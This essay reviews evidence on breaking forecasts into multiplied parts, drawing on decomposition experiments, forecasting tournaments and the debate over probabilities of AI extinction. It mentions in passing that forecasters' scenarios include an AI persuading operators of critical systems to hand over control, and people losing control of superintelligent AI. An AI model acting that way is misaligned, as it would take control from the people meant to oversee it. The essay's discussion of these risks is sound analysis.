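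In *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, published in The MIT Press Reader, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks find the jam result less persuasive. Most of the students who gave reasons had to taste all five jams first and then explain their reactions from memory. In an early version, five students gave their reasons right after tasting each jam, and their ratings were closer to the experts', but five people are too few to support a firm conclusion. The jam study does not appear to have had a large direct replication.

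The evidence is weak for the bolder claim that people make better complex choices when distracted from thinking about them. In one early experiment described by Newell and Shanks, 60% of participants picked the best of four cars after a distraction, compared with 25% after deliberating. A later experiment with almost 400 people found no advantage for distraction. Sher and Winkielman (2014) counter that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences in general.

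Research on verbal overshadowing, in which describing something makes it harder to recognize, has a better replication record. In the original 1990 experiments, people watched a video of a bank robbery, and those who then described the robber were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues repeated the procedure in many laboratories for their *Registered replication report* (2014). Describing the robber reduced correct identifications by 4 points when people did so immediately after the video and by 16 points when they waited 20 minutes. The effect therefore depends heavily on timing, and these experiments tested memory for a face.

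Judging jam is also a poor proxy for forecasting. The students had tasted the jams and had years of experience of liking and disliking food. The study measured their judgments against expert opinion, but a forecast is right or wrong regardless of what experts think.

An experiment by Halberstadt and Levine in 1999 comes much closer. *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful*, a chapter in a book on predicting American college basketball, reports that they asked self-described experts to predict eight games in a round of the national tournament. Those who had to list three reasons for each prediction picked 65.2% of the winners, and those told to follow their gut picked 70.4%. The gap is less than half a game out of eight. The betting market's favorites won 78.1% of the time, so both groups would have done better by following the published betting line.

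Halberstadt and Levine suggest that looking for reasons may lead people to focus on details and neglect base rates, such as how well a team usually plays. A model that started from those base rates might correct this. The chapter also describes research by Tina Kiesler and colleagues in which the people who knew most about basketball were the worst at picking winners, because they relied too much on their specific knowledge. This finding is a problem for the argument that tacit judgment is valuable because experts know more than they can say. It also fits poorly with the view of Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) that giving reasons is most likely to do harm when people know little about the subject.

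The kind of reason people list also matters. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people list reasons for and against each of two possible answers to a question, then choose one and state how likely it was to be right. Their confidence matched their accuracy better when they did this, and in a follow-up experiment the benefit came from listing reasons against the chosen answer. Listing reasons can therefore worsen people's choice of answer in one setting and improve their probability estimates in another. None of these experiments involved multiplying the probabilities of separate stages.

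### Telling judgment from bias

If experts cannot state their reasons for a view, nobody else can tell whether they have any. Helen Toner, now an AI policy researcher, raised this problem in a comment on Karnofsky's post. She wrote that someone who is weighing many perspectives will respond to the refutation of one argument by offering another, but so will someone who is rationalizing. Beckstead worried about rationalizing in this way himself. Someone with ten arguments for a view can lose any one of them and still feel secure in the other nine, so he recommended that cluster thinkers re-examine the rest whenever one is badly weakened.

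Karnofsky agrees that the difference is often hard to detect and says he has made mistakes in both directions. When he is unsure, he gives the other person's view intermediate weight, and he thinks people should be slower to dismiss a view when they have other reasons to consider its holder credible. He also denies that explicit models escape the problem, writing that transparency of thought "should not be confused with rationality of thought". The most important inputs are often guesses, and a motivated author can adjust them until the model gives the desired answer.

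This reply makes credibility depend on something other than the explanation, and the most obvious candidate is a record of accurate forecasts. People who give holistic percentages can build such a record on questions that resolve sooner than those about human extinction, without explaining how they reached their numbers. The forecasts do have to be numerical, because a Brier score cannot be calculated from words like "maybe" and "probably".

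## The case that numbers mainly make a judgment look accountable

A forecaster's record of accurate forecasts can support an unexplained probability of extinction from AI only if skill on ordinary questions carries over to questions about extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it does not. They also reject the other ways of supporting such a probability, and conclude that putting a number on the risk makes speculation look like evidence.

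Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing public policy on forecasts, but not to forecasting as research or as a help to private decisions. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons, whereas someone betting on a horse race doesn't have to justify their odds. If a government stopped companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, everyone who benefits from those models would have to make a sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore ask whether a forecaster could convince a skeptic, which is a test that even an accurate forecast could fail.

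### Three ways to support a probability

The most familiar support for a probability estimate is a record of similar cases, called a reference class. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of comparable drivers. The insurer has to choose which drivers count as comparable, but the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For AI extinction, people have suggested the extinction of other animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from these cases about the main uncertainties, whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

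A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. AI forecasters have no comparable theory. Some estimate how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming that it will need as much as the human brain uses, but this assumption is much shakier than the asteroid calculations and has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the AI.

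That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent months forecasting such risks and trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to distinguish from zero on a chart. The participants' written explanations were mostly stories about what AI might do, such as persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control.

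An explicit model would still require judgment, because its author must allow for the chance that the model is wrong, and that probability can't be calculated from the model itself. Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two was such a judgment.

### Track records and rare events

Few people would believe a forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year, even one with an excellent record on elections. Narayanan and Kapoor think a good record gives no more support to a forecast of AI extinction, because extinction is so unlike anything forecasters have been tested on.

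They add that scoring rules barely penalize people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Each forecasts a different set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better Brier score, and conclude that a habit of overestimating rare risks is undetectable.

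This goes too far. The number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in how those questions turn out outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, a similar calculation gives roughly 80,000 questions, about 800 of them on events with a true probability below 1%. Checking calibration directly takes even fewer. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, they have probably been exaggerating, since accurate forecasts would produce that result only about 5% of the time. So exaggeration can be detected for rare events that resolve often enough. The problem of the alien landing remains, because a forecaster who is well calibrated on rare floods and coups may still know nothing about AI extinction.

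### A reply from Metaculus

Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers, for example when they call a risk "negligible."

She imagines two people who put the chance that AI causes human extinction at one in a million and at 10%. The first thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and the second thinks there is an 80% chance. If the attack happened, the first person would raise their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The second would raise theirs only to 10.2%, because they already expected such an attack.

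The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an event that would raise the risk to one in a thousand implies a current risk of at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the stated one in a million. Hickman describes the increase as tenfold, which would have been consistent. The error supports her argument, because no reader could have caught it if the person had only promised to become "more concerned".

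Hickman also thinks changes in a forecast are informative. On December 15, 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their forecast had reached 45% by January 28 and jumped to 70% on February 11, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on February 24. This is one favorable example from geopolitics, where Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works. News about Ukraine arrived every day and the answer came within weeks, but they expect little evidence that would change anyone's mind about AI extinction.

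The two sides come closest to agreeing on short-term forecasts of AI progress. Hickman thinks people who are repeatedly surprised by the pace of progress deserve less trust when they dismiss AI as hype. Narayanan and Kapoor also want forecasts of AI milestones, although they warn that the questions can be misleading. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. A good record on milestones would be some evidence of good judgment about Carlsmith's first factor, whether the relevant AI becomes feasible, but much weaker evidence of good judgment about whether people could keep control of it.

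### Opinions treated as measurements

The objection to these probabilities is strongest when a government uses them in a cost-benefit calculation. With a world population of eight billion, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 800,000. The first figure could seem to justify halting AI development. If nobody has good grounds for choosing between 1% and 0.01%, the government cannot use the calculation to decide which policy to adopt.

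The objection is weaker against people who use a number to say what they think. Narayanan and Kapoor want to "cut the charade of quantification", partly because people interpret the same percentage so differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that 15% is about a thousand times the figure they would call techno-optimistic. That puts their limit at about 0.015%, which is more informative than saying that Khan's figure was far too high.

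They want forecasters to clearly explain the method and evidence behind each forecast, not to stop publishing. By that standard, Carlsmith's report is more useful than a survey that reports only researchers' average answers. They say policymakers should ignore such averages.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies equally to confident low estimates. A forecaster who says 0.01% has no better reference class or theory than one who says 10%. They acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set this aside because high estimates are being used to justify restrictions on freedom, and they think people who want restrictions should bear the burden of proof. That may be the right principle for deciding who has to justify a policy, but it doesn't make a low estimate more likely to be true.

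Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, a claim they promise to defend in a later essay. A reader commented that, given the uncertainty, if policies should be helpful even when the risk is negligible, they should also be helpful when it is high. One can know that a policy increases a risk without knowing how large the risk is, but the claim still needs evidence beyond doubts about other people's probabilities.

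### Distrust and the demand for numbers

Theodore Porter, a historian of science, argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that experts and officials tend to adopt strict rules of calculation when outsiders distrust their discretion. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), he writes that tacit knowledge works best within close-knit groups, while numbers suit an audience of strangers.

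His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built flood defenses and waterways. According to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of the book, people early in the twentieth century usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone. A 1936 law then required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction could be authorized. Power companies and railroads, which resented competition from public dams and canals, sent representatives to congressional hearings to challenge the Corps's figures. The power companies said the Corps overstated the benefits of its dams because it ignored how demand for electricity varies over the day.

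A more serious challenge came from other agencies. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive assigned the project according to whether flood control or irrigation would bring the greater benefit. The two agencies calculated benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. To avoid another one, officials pushed for uniform methods and brought in economists to apply them.

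Twenty-five years after the book came out, Porter wrote that the engineers had adopted cost-benefit analysis reluctantly. They already had firm ideas about where dams and canals belonged, and political bargaining had always been part of the planning. When critics challenged them, they adopted "the pose that it was all a matter of calculation".

If explicit calculation usually spreads this way, demand for it reflects how little an audience trusts the experts and may have nothing to do with accuracy. Both agencies on the Kings River had calculations, at least one of which was wrong. Something similar may happen with AI risk. Journalists report Hinton's unexplained 10% because of his reputation, while an unknown researcher with the same hunch would probably have to show some working. This is a conjecture, since Porter's evidence comes from other professions.

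Distrust can also be deserved. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, contrasts open, quantitative American regulation with a British style that relied on private discretion. The review attributes the mad cow epidemic largely to complacency in the British government, which had not even created a database of affected cattle and herds.

### What legibility leaves out

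In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott uses "legibility" for the simplifications, such as permanent surnames and standard measures, that let officials record and control a society from a distance. This is broader than the ease of inspecting an argument. In eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, officials valued forests for the timber they could sell and ignored the fodder, fruit and medicines that local people gathered there. Foresters then replanted the land with rows of same-age trees of a single species, which were easier to count and cut. Yields were good for nearly a century, but the new forests exhausted the soil and were more vulnerable to disease and storms.

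People also adapt to whatever an official measures. In Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), Scott describes a French tax on doors and windows, which let an assessor estimate a house's size by walking around it. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, and their health suffered for generations. Forecasters whose audience rewards tidy calculations could similarly leave out anything that doesn't fit into a stage of the calculation, and the rules of thumb that Karnofsky relies on would be among the first things they omitted.

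Scott does not think outsiders should simply defer to people with local knowledge. He accepts that a stranger who depends on a local guide is easily manipulated, and that practical knowledge is often tied to domination and monopoly. The economist Brad DeLong presses this point in a reply for Cato Unbound. In the late Roman Empire, the landlord Flavius Apion, who also headed the emperor's bureaucracy, had armed men beat tenants who displeased him. The emperor could do little to protect them because he could not see what was happening in the countryside. A legislator who relies on the unexplained hunch of an AI company's employee faces a milder version of the same problem, especially when deciding whether to regulate that company.

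### What an audit trail is good for

In a passage niplav quotes from *Judgmental forecasting* (2006), Lawrence and colleagues observed that some forecasting researchers have recommended decomposition, or splitting a question into parts, because it leaves an audit trail. They also warned that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the parts are harder or less familiar to judge than the whole, or if making so many judgments tires the forecaster. Decomposition can therefore make a forecast easier to defend but less accurate.

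An audit trail can still be useful. Porter notes that once the Corps had announced a cost-benefit standard, its opponents could hold it to that standard in hearings and in court. The power companies could name a specific omission, which would have been impossible if the engineers had simply said that a dam was a good idea. Readers can likewise check Carlsmith's six factors for omissions.

These benefits depend on the estimate actually coming from the calculation. Someone who starts with a hunch and builds a model to justify it gives critics something to attack, but refuting the model will not change their mind. Muehlhauser avoided this problem by saying that his probabilities of consciousness were intuitive.

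## Laboratory experiments on breaking an estimate into parts

Breaking a forecast into parts leaves an audit trail that makes it easier to defend, and is also supposed to make it more accurate. Psychologists began testing the effect on accuracy in the 1970s, mostly by asking students to estimate quantities that the experimenters could look up in an almanac.

### Tobacco, dropouts and postcards

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) gave 151 students at the Wharton business school three or five questions each, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. About half the students in each class estimated each answer directly. The others answered a series of smaller questions, and the researchers combined their answers into an estimate. For example, to estimate how many students dropped out of high school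 in 1969, these students gave the country's population, the percentage of people in school, the percentage of those in high school, and the percentage of high school students who dropped out.

The researchers scored each answer by what later studies call the error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value, divided by the smaller. If the true value is 10, answers of 2 and 50 both have an error ratio of 5, and a perfect answer has a ratio of 1. The ratio treats overestimates and underestimates alike, and it makes errors about dropouts comparable to errors about pounds of tobacco.

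Across three groups of students, decomposition gave a lower median error ratio in 11 of 13 comparisons, tied in one and was very slightly worse in the other. It helped most on the questions students knew least about. On the tobacco question, 64% of the holistic estimates were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones.

The hardest question was how many handwritten postcards Philadelphia high schools had submitted in a contest to win a rock concert. In one group, decomposition reduced the median error ratio from 831 to 148, a big improvement, but the estimates were still too inaccurate to be useful. The true number was 66.5 million. The original paper misprinted it as 66.5 billion, and other researchers repeated the error.

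MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a similar study in 1988 and also found that decomposition helped. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong reanalyzed the results and found that the benefit depended on the question. Decomposition reduced the typical error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0 on six questions with very large answers and wide disagreement among participants. It increased the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3 on five questions with smaller answers and less disagreement.

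### Ten quantities in 1994

MacGregor and Armstrong then ran their own experiment, with 280 people who answered advertisements in a student newspaper. They randomly assigned participants to holistic or decomposed versions of ten questions and collected 1,078 estimates. They expected decomposition to help when people were very uncertain and the answer was extreme, which they defined as having at least seven digits. The average error ratios were:

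| Quantity (US unless stated) | Correct answer | Holistic | Decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
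| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Auto accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat produced in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Decomposition did better on five of the six extreme quantities, although only the results for area, accidents and wheat were individually statistically significant. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain as roughly 20-fold, but they got this figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing them gives a median improvement of about fourfold. Decomposition did worse on three of the four ordinary quantities, significantly so only for Argentine immigrants, and did significantly better on the fourth, the coin.

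The question about auto accidents shows how decomposition can correct a shared mistake. The middle half of the holistic estimates ran from about 100,000 to 1.5 million. Participants agreed more closely here than on any other extreme quantity, and nearly all were far too low. The decomposed estimates were much closer to the truth but more spread out. The improvement looks large, but the error ratio of 1.86 looks too low. According to the paper's figures on spread, a quarter of the decomposed estimates were below about 1.2 million, at least 20 times too low, which would push the average error ratio above 2.

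For the question about Argentine immigrants, more than three-quarters of the decomposed estimates were too high, and a quarter were above 500,000. People's estimates of the US population, which the calculation used, were typically off by only a factor of two, so most of the error came from the other parts. With a population of about 250 million, those parts had to multiply to about 1 in 90,000 to give the right answer. People probably have little intuition for fractions that small.

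Decomposition was better at preventing very large errors than at producing close answers. Across the ten questions, 10.9% of the holistic estimates and 9.0% of the decomposed ones were within 10% of the truth. Both groups expected to do far better, though the decomposition group was slightly less overconfident.

### When decomposition should help

MacGregor and Armstrong give three conditions for decomposition to work well:

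- The target is hard to estimate directly.
- Each part is easier to estimate than the target, in the sense that its relative error is smaller.
- Errors in the parts do not have a strong positive correlation.

The last condition matters because multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). If one is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the errors almost cancel, and the product is 4% too low (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96).

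Combining estimates of parts can give a worse answer than estimating the whole directly, even when each part is much easier to estimate. Suppose a holistic estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 10, and each of four parts is typically wrong by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, the product of the parts is typically wrong by a factor of about 4, because independent errors grow on a log scale with the square root of the number of parts (2^√4 = 4). If the errors all point the same way, the product is wrong by a factor of 2⁴ = 16, and the holistic estimate is better. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later summary of the method, suggests splitting the same problem in several ways and reconciling the results.

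The wheat question met all three conditions, and breaking it into parts helped. The parts of the presidents question were easier to estimate, but most people already knew roughly how many presidents there had been. In the question about Argentine immigrants, the parts were as hard to estimate as the target, and the errors were not independent.

The conditions under which decomposition helps are difficult to check in advance. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend a trial run with about 20 people, and advise against decomposition if the holistic estimates are less spread out than the decomposed ones. But holistic estimates can agree closely because everyone is making the same mistake, and following the rule would have meant rejecting decomposition for auto accidents, where it helped most.

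Who chooses the parts may also matter. In the 1975 study, two of the researchers and another professor chose them, and looked for parts about which people had fairly good information. Armstrong and colleagues also compared 11 students who split two questions themselves with 11 who received a ready-made split. The students who made their own split did worse on both questions, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) found that people could learn to construct complete and useful calculations for checking an estimate, but that false beliefs about the inputs could seriously bias the result.

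### Studies that found no benefit or harm

*Divide and conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) reported the clearest null result. Participants gave a range of possible values for each almanac quantity, including a value they thought the truth had only a 1% chance of exceeding. Some estimated the quantity directly, some used parts supplied by the experimenters, and some chose their own parts. Decomposition had no significant effect on accuracy or calibration, whoever chose the parts, though direct estimates tended to be too low and decomposed ones too high. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, these participants said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. If so, finding the parts easier to estimate is not enough to show that splitting the question will help.

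Decomposition did not reduce overconfidence in *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* either. Advanced programming students estimated how long their own projects would take, both as a whole and task by task. Almost half the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails of the students' estimated ranges, with no difference between the two methods.

Decomposition made estimates of remembered events less accurate in a study by Belli, Schwarz and colleagues (2000), *Decomposition Can Harm the Accuracy of Behavioural Frequency Reports*. They asked employees of a survey research center how many phone calls they had made at work, then checked the answers against billing records. People who gave one figure for their local calls over six months reported 21% too few, while those who gave a figure for each month reported 189% too many. The researchers suggest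 that people tend to overestimate small categories and underestimate large ones, so adding many small categories inflates the total. Many of the individual comparisons were not significant, but decomposed questions led to more overreporting in every comparison with the records. Because the study added estimates rather than multiplying them, it bears only indirectly on multiplicative decomposition.

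Some researchers have found benefits in tasks closer to business forecasting. In a passage quoted in *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, Lawrence and colleagues describe an experiment in which people predicted a series of figures more accurately by estimating its trend and seasonal pattern separately. They also warn, following Goodwin and Wright (1993), that the parts can be harder to judge than the whole. The 1994 experiment gives this warning some support, since people using decomposition rated their own knowledge lower. According to *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments*, decomposing a problem dogmatically, at the expense of simplicity, may also lead to worse conclusions than unaided judgment.

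Ratings have no true value to check them against, so researchers have to measure consistency. Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, asked people to evaluate colleges either as a whole or one characteristic at a time. When combined, the separate ratings were more closely related to the colleges' characteristics than the overall ratings were. They also agreed better with people's choices between pairs of colleges, though in one experiment this held for a set of 10 colleges but not for a set of 60. Participants still preferred giving overall ratings, so people's preference for holistic judgment is weak evidence that it works better.

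### Experiments with probabilities

A few experiments used probabilities instead of quantities, and their results conflict. In *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability forecasts* (1988), Wright, Saunders and Ayton had 36 people forecast real events, including combinations of events. Forecasts calculated from the parts were no better calibrated than holistic ones and no better at separating events that happened from those that did not.

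*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) found a benefit. Graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by way of a related event, and the second method gave more accurate probabilities. The usual formula for combining such estimates is

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B).

If B has a probability of 0.6, and A has a probability of 0.9 with B and 0.3 without it, the probability of A is (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.66. This is a weighted average of 0.9 and 0.3, so it can be less extreme than either. The study attributes part of the benefit to this moderating effect. Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages, as Carlsmith does, has no such effect, because each further stage lowers the product. A benefit from averaging is therefore little reason to expect one from Carlsmith's method.

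### Applying the conditions to AI catastrophe

The chance of an AI catastrophe is hard to estimate directly, as the wide spread of answers in the 2023 survey of AI researchers suggests. It is less clear whether this chance is extreme in the sense that mattered in MacGregor and Armstrong's 1994 study. A probability cannot have seven digits before the decimal point, but they say that very small numbers could also count, such as an American's chance of dying of botulism in the next year, which they put at 1 in 100 million. They expected people to overestimate such numbers.

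Decomposition might therefore correct a holistic estimate that is much too high if the true chance of catastrophe is one in a million. The 1994 results give no reason to expect it to help if the true chance is an ordinary number like 10%. People would have to settle much of the dispute about AI risk to know which case applies. Asking a trial group would not tell them, because the surveyed researchers' median of 5% is not extreme, while some superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

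AI forecasts fall furthest short of the requirement that the parts be easier to estimate than the whole. The questions about tobacco and dropouts both began with the US population, which most students knew roughly and anyone could look up. None of Carlsmith's six factors is so well known or easy to look up. Forecasters can at least consult trends for the first, whether the relevant AI becomes feasible by 2070, but the later ones concern how AI systems and the people deploying them would behave in circumstances nobody has observed. Researchers could ask many people to estimate both the overall probability and each factor, then check whether they disagree less about the factors. This would be imperfect evidence, since people can agree on a wrong answer.

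Errors in the factors are also likely to be correlated, because someone who underestimates how capable AI will become may underestimate several factors at once. If all six were 20% too low, their product would be about a quarter of its correct value.

The experiments leave open whether a decomposed estimate is more likely to be too high or too low. Yudkowsky and other critics expect multiplied probabilities to be too low, but the decomposed estimates in the studies by Henrion and colleagues and Belli and colleagues tended to be too high, as did those for Argentine immigrants. Both could be right, because people may overestimate tiny shares of a population but underestimate the chance of passing through several stages that each seem fairly likely.

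The measure of success also differs. Nobody can look up the true probability of a one-time event, so nobody can calculate an error ratio for it. Even where the true probability is known, as in a game of chance, a mistake with a larger error ratio can add less to the Brier score. Saying 1% when the true chance is 0.1% gives an error ratio of 10 but adds less than 0.0001 to the expected Brier score. Saying 40% when the true chance is 60% gives an error ratio of only 1.5 but adds 0.04, about 500 times as much. A method that prevents tenfold errors about rare events could therefore do little to improve a forecaster's Brier score.

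*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* cites Carlsmith's report as an example of multiplying probabilities and argues that most of the published experiments tested something quite different. It proposes a direct test in which four forecasters spend 20 minutes on each question and are randomly assigned to use decomposition or not. Together they could make 70 forecasts in under six hours, but a sample that small would reveal only a large difference. Other researchers have tested decomposition on forecasts made by people and by language models.

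## Forecasting tournaments and the use of explicit reasoning methods

From 2011 to 2015, the research agency of the US intelligence community ran a forecasting tournament on political and economic events. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate daily probabilities on questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental ballistic missile by a given date. Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which also ran a randomized experiment on whether an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning makes people better forecasters.

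### The Good Judgment Project's experiment

The team recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations, blogs and word of mouth. In the last two years, about 83% of them were men, their average age was 41, and two-thirds reported some graduate education. Each year the volunteers chose from a pool of 100 to 150 questions and could change their forecasts until a question closed. They could earn up to $250 in gift certificates for answering enough questions, with no bonus for accuracy.

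Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) describe the training in *Developing expert political judgment*. At the start, they randomly assigned each volunteer to a training group or an untrained control group. In the first year, one course taught people to look for base rates, average independent estimates, use historical trends cautiously and find statistical models. Another taught them to challenge their assumptions, identify the main causes, imagine the best and worst cases, and check that the probabilities of the possible outcomes were consistent. The team merged the two courses in the second year. In the third, it revised the material and added a unit on politics, producing ten principles with the acronym CHAMPS KNOW.

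The scores use Brier's original formula, which adds up the squared errors for every outcome and runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, this gives twice the score of the 0-to-1 version, so someone who always answers 50% gets 0.5. Each score is an average over all the days a question was open, which rewards people for reaching the right answer early.

| Year | Training | Control group | Trained group | Improvement |
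|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probability | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1 | Scenarios | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | Both, combined | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | CHAMPS KNOW | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | CHAMPS KNOW, slightly revised | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Every difference was statistically significant, with about 100 to 200 people in each group. This is a good result for an hour's work, and it comes from real forecasts, unlike most of the laboratory evidence.

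The results from the four years are not independent, because people who returned stayed in the same group. Among new recruits, training improved scores by 10% in the second year, 3% in the third and 7% in the fourth, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The groups were small, so there may have been too little data to detect an effect. Chang and colleagues also excluded anyone who answered 30 or fewer questions in a year. If training affected who answered more than 30, the remaining groups were not quite comparable.

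### What the training can be credited with

None of the ten principles is decomposition, which means splitting a question into parts. The closest, "mathematical and statistical models", encouraged people to find and use existing models. The experiment therefore shows that the combined advice about probability improves forecasts, but it can't show that decomposition does.

The content of the training may not explain its whole benefit. The two first-year courses had little in common apart from warnings about bias, yet they worked equally well. Trained forecasters also updated more often in the first year, making 1.58 forecasts per question compared with 1.35 in the control group, and people who updated more often were more accurate. Chang and colleagues' statistical analysis suggests that extra updating accounted for some of the benefit in the first and third years, but not in the second and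 fourth. A course could increase updating simply by getting people more interested in their forecasts.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters who explained a forecast in writing could tick boxes to show which principles they had used. Chang and colleagues compared the scores of the forecasts that accompanied 6,714 explanations, adjusted for question difficulty. Lower scores are again better.

| Principle ticked | Explanations | Average adjusted score |
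|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
| Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
| Select the right questions, or the right level of effort | 330 | 0.26 |
| Know the power players and their preferences | 1,506 | 0.36 |
| Hunt for the right information | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| Wildcards, accidents and black swans | 400 | 0.40 |
| Adjust and update forecasts when appropriate | 1,239 | 0.44 |
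| Norms and protocols of institutions | 847 | 0.44 |
| Other perspectives should inform forecasts | 531 | 0.63 |
| Post-mortem analysis | 88 | 1.04 |
| No box ticked | 2,087 | 0.37 |
| Control group (no boxes offered) | 6,622 | 0.49 |

Using comparison classes was the only principle with a statistically significant link to better forecasts. A comparison class, also called a reference class, supplies a base rate. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, US intelligence agencies were highly confident that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but Chang and colleagues note that the agencies' assessments never discussed a base rate. At the time, 26 of 194 countries had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so a forecaster who knew nothing else about Iraq would have started with a probability of about 13%.

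Forecasts that drew on mathematical models also had good scores, but the link was not statistically significant (p = 0.125). Few explanations mentioned models. Two principles, taking other perspectives and post-mortem analysis, were associated with worse scores. Chang and colleagues think the second result arose because people usually conduct a post-mortem after a bad forecast.

These results are correlations between the methods forecasters said they used and how well they scored. The adjustment for difficulty does not remove differences between forecasters, and the most able ones may have been more inclined to use base rates. Chang and colleagues warn against concluding that the other principles were useless, and call for experiments that test each one separately. Even if using comparison classes improves forecasts, it offers little help with AI extinction, for which Narayanan and Kapoor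 argue there is no informative comparison class.

### How superforecasters work

The project called the most accurate 2% of its volunteers "superforecasters". About 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next, so luck cannot explain most of their success. If they typically split questions into parts, that would be some evidence that the practice is useful.

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019) summarizes what Tetlock learned from studying and interviewing superforecasters. They sometimes start by "Fermi-izing" a question, or splitting it into parts. They then look for base rates, adjust cautiously for the details of the case, seek other people's views and repeat the process until it stops being worthwhile. The final forecast combines several models, comparison classes and opinions. This resembles Karnofsky's cluster thinking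 more than a single chain of probabilities.

One of Tetlock's examples concerns whether tests on the body of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium, a radioactive poison. The polonium could have come from Israel, a Palestinian rival, or someone who tampered with the remains, but a careless forecaster might answer only the easier question of whether Israel would have been willing to kill him. Breaking the question down reveals other ways the answer could be yes, and the forecaster adds their probabilities together. Carlsmith instead multiplies the probabilities of his stages, so evidence that superforecasters break questions down is not necessarily evidence that they use his method.

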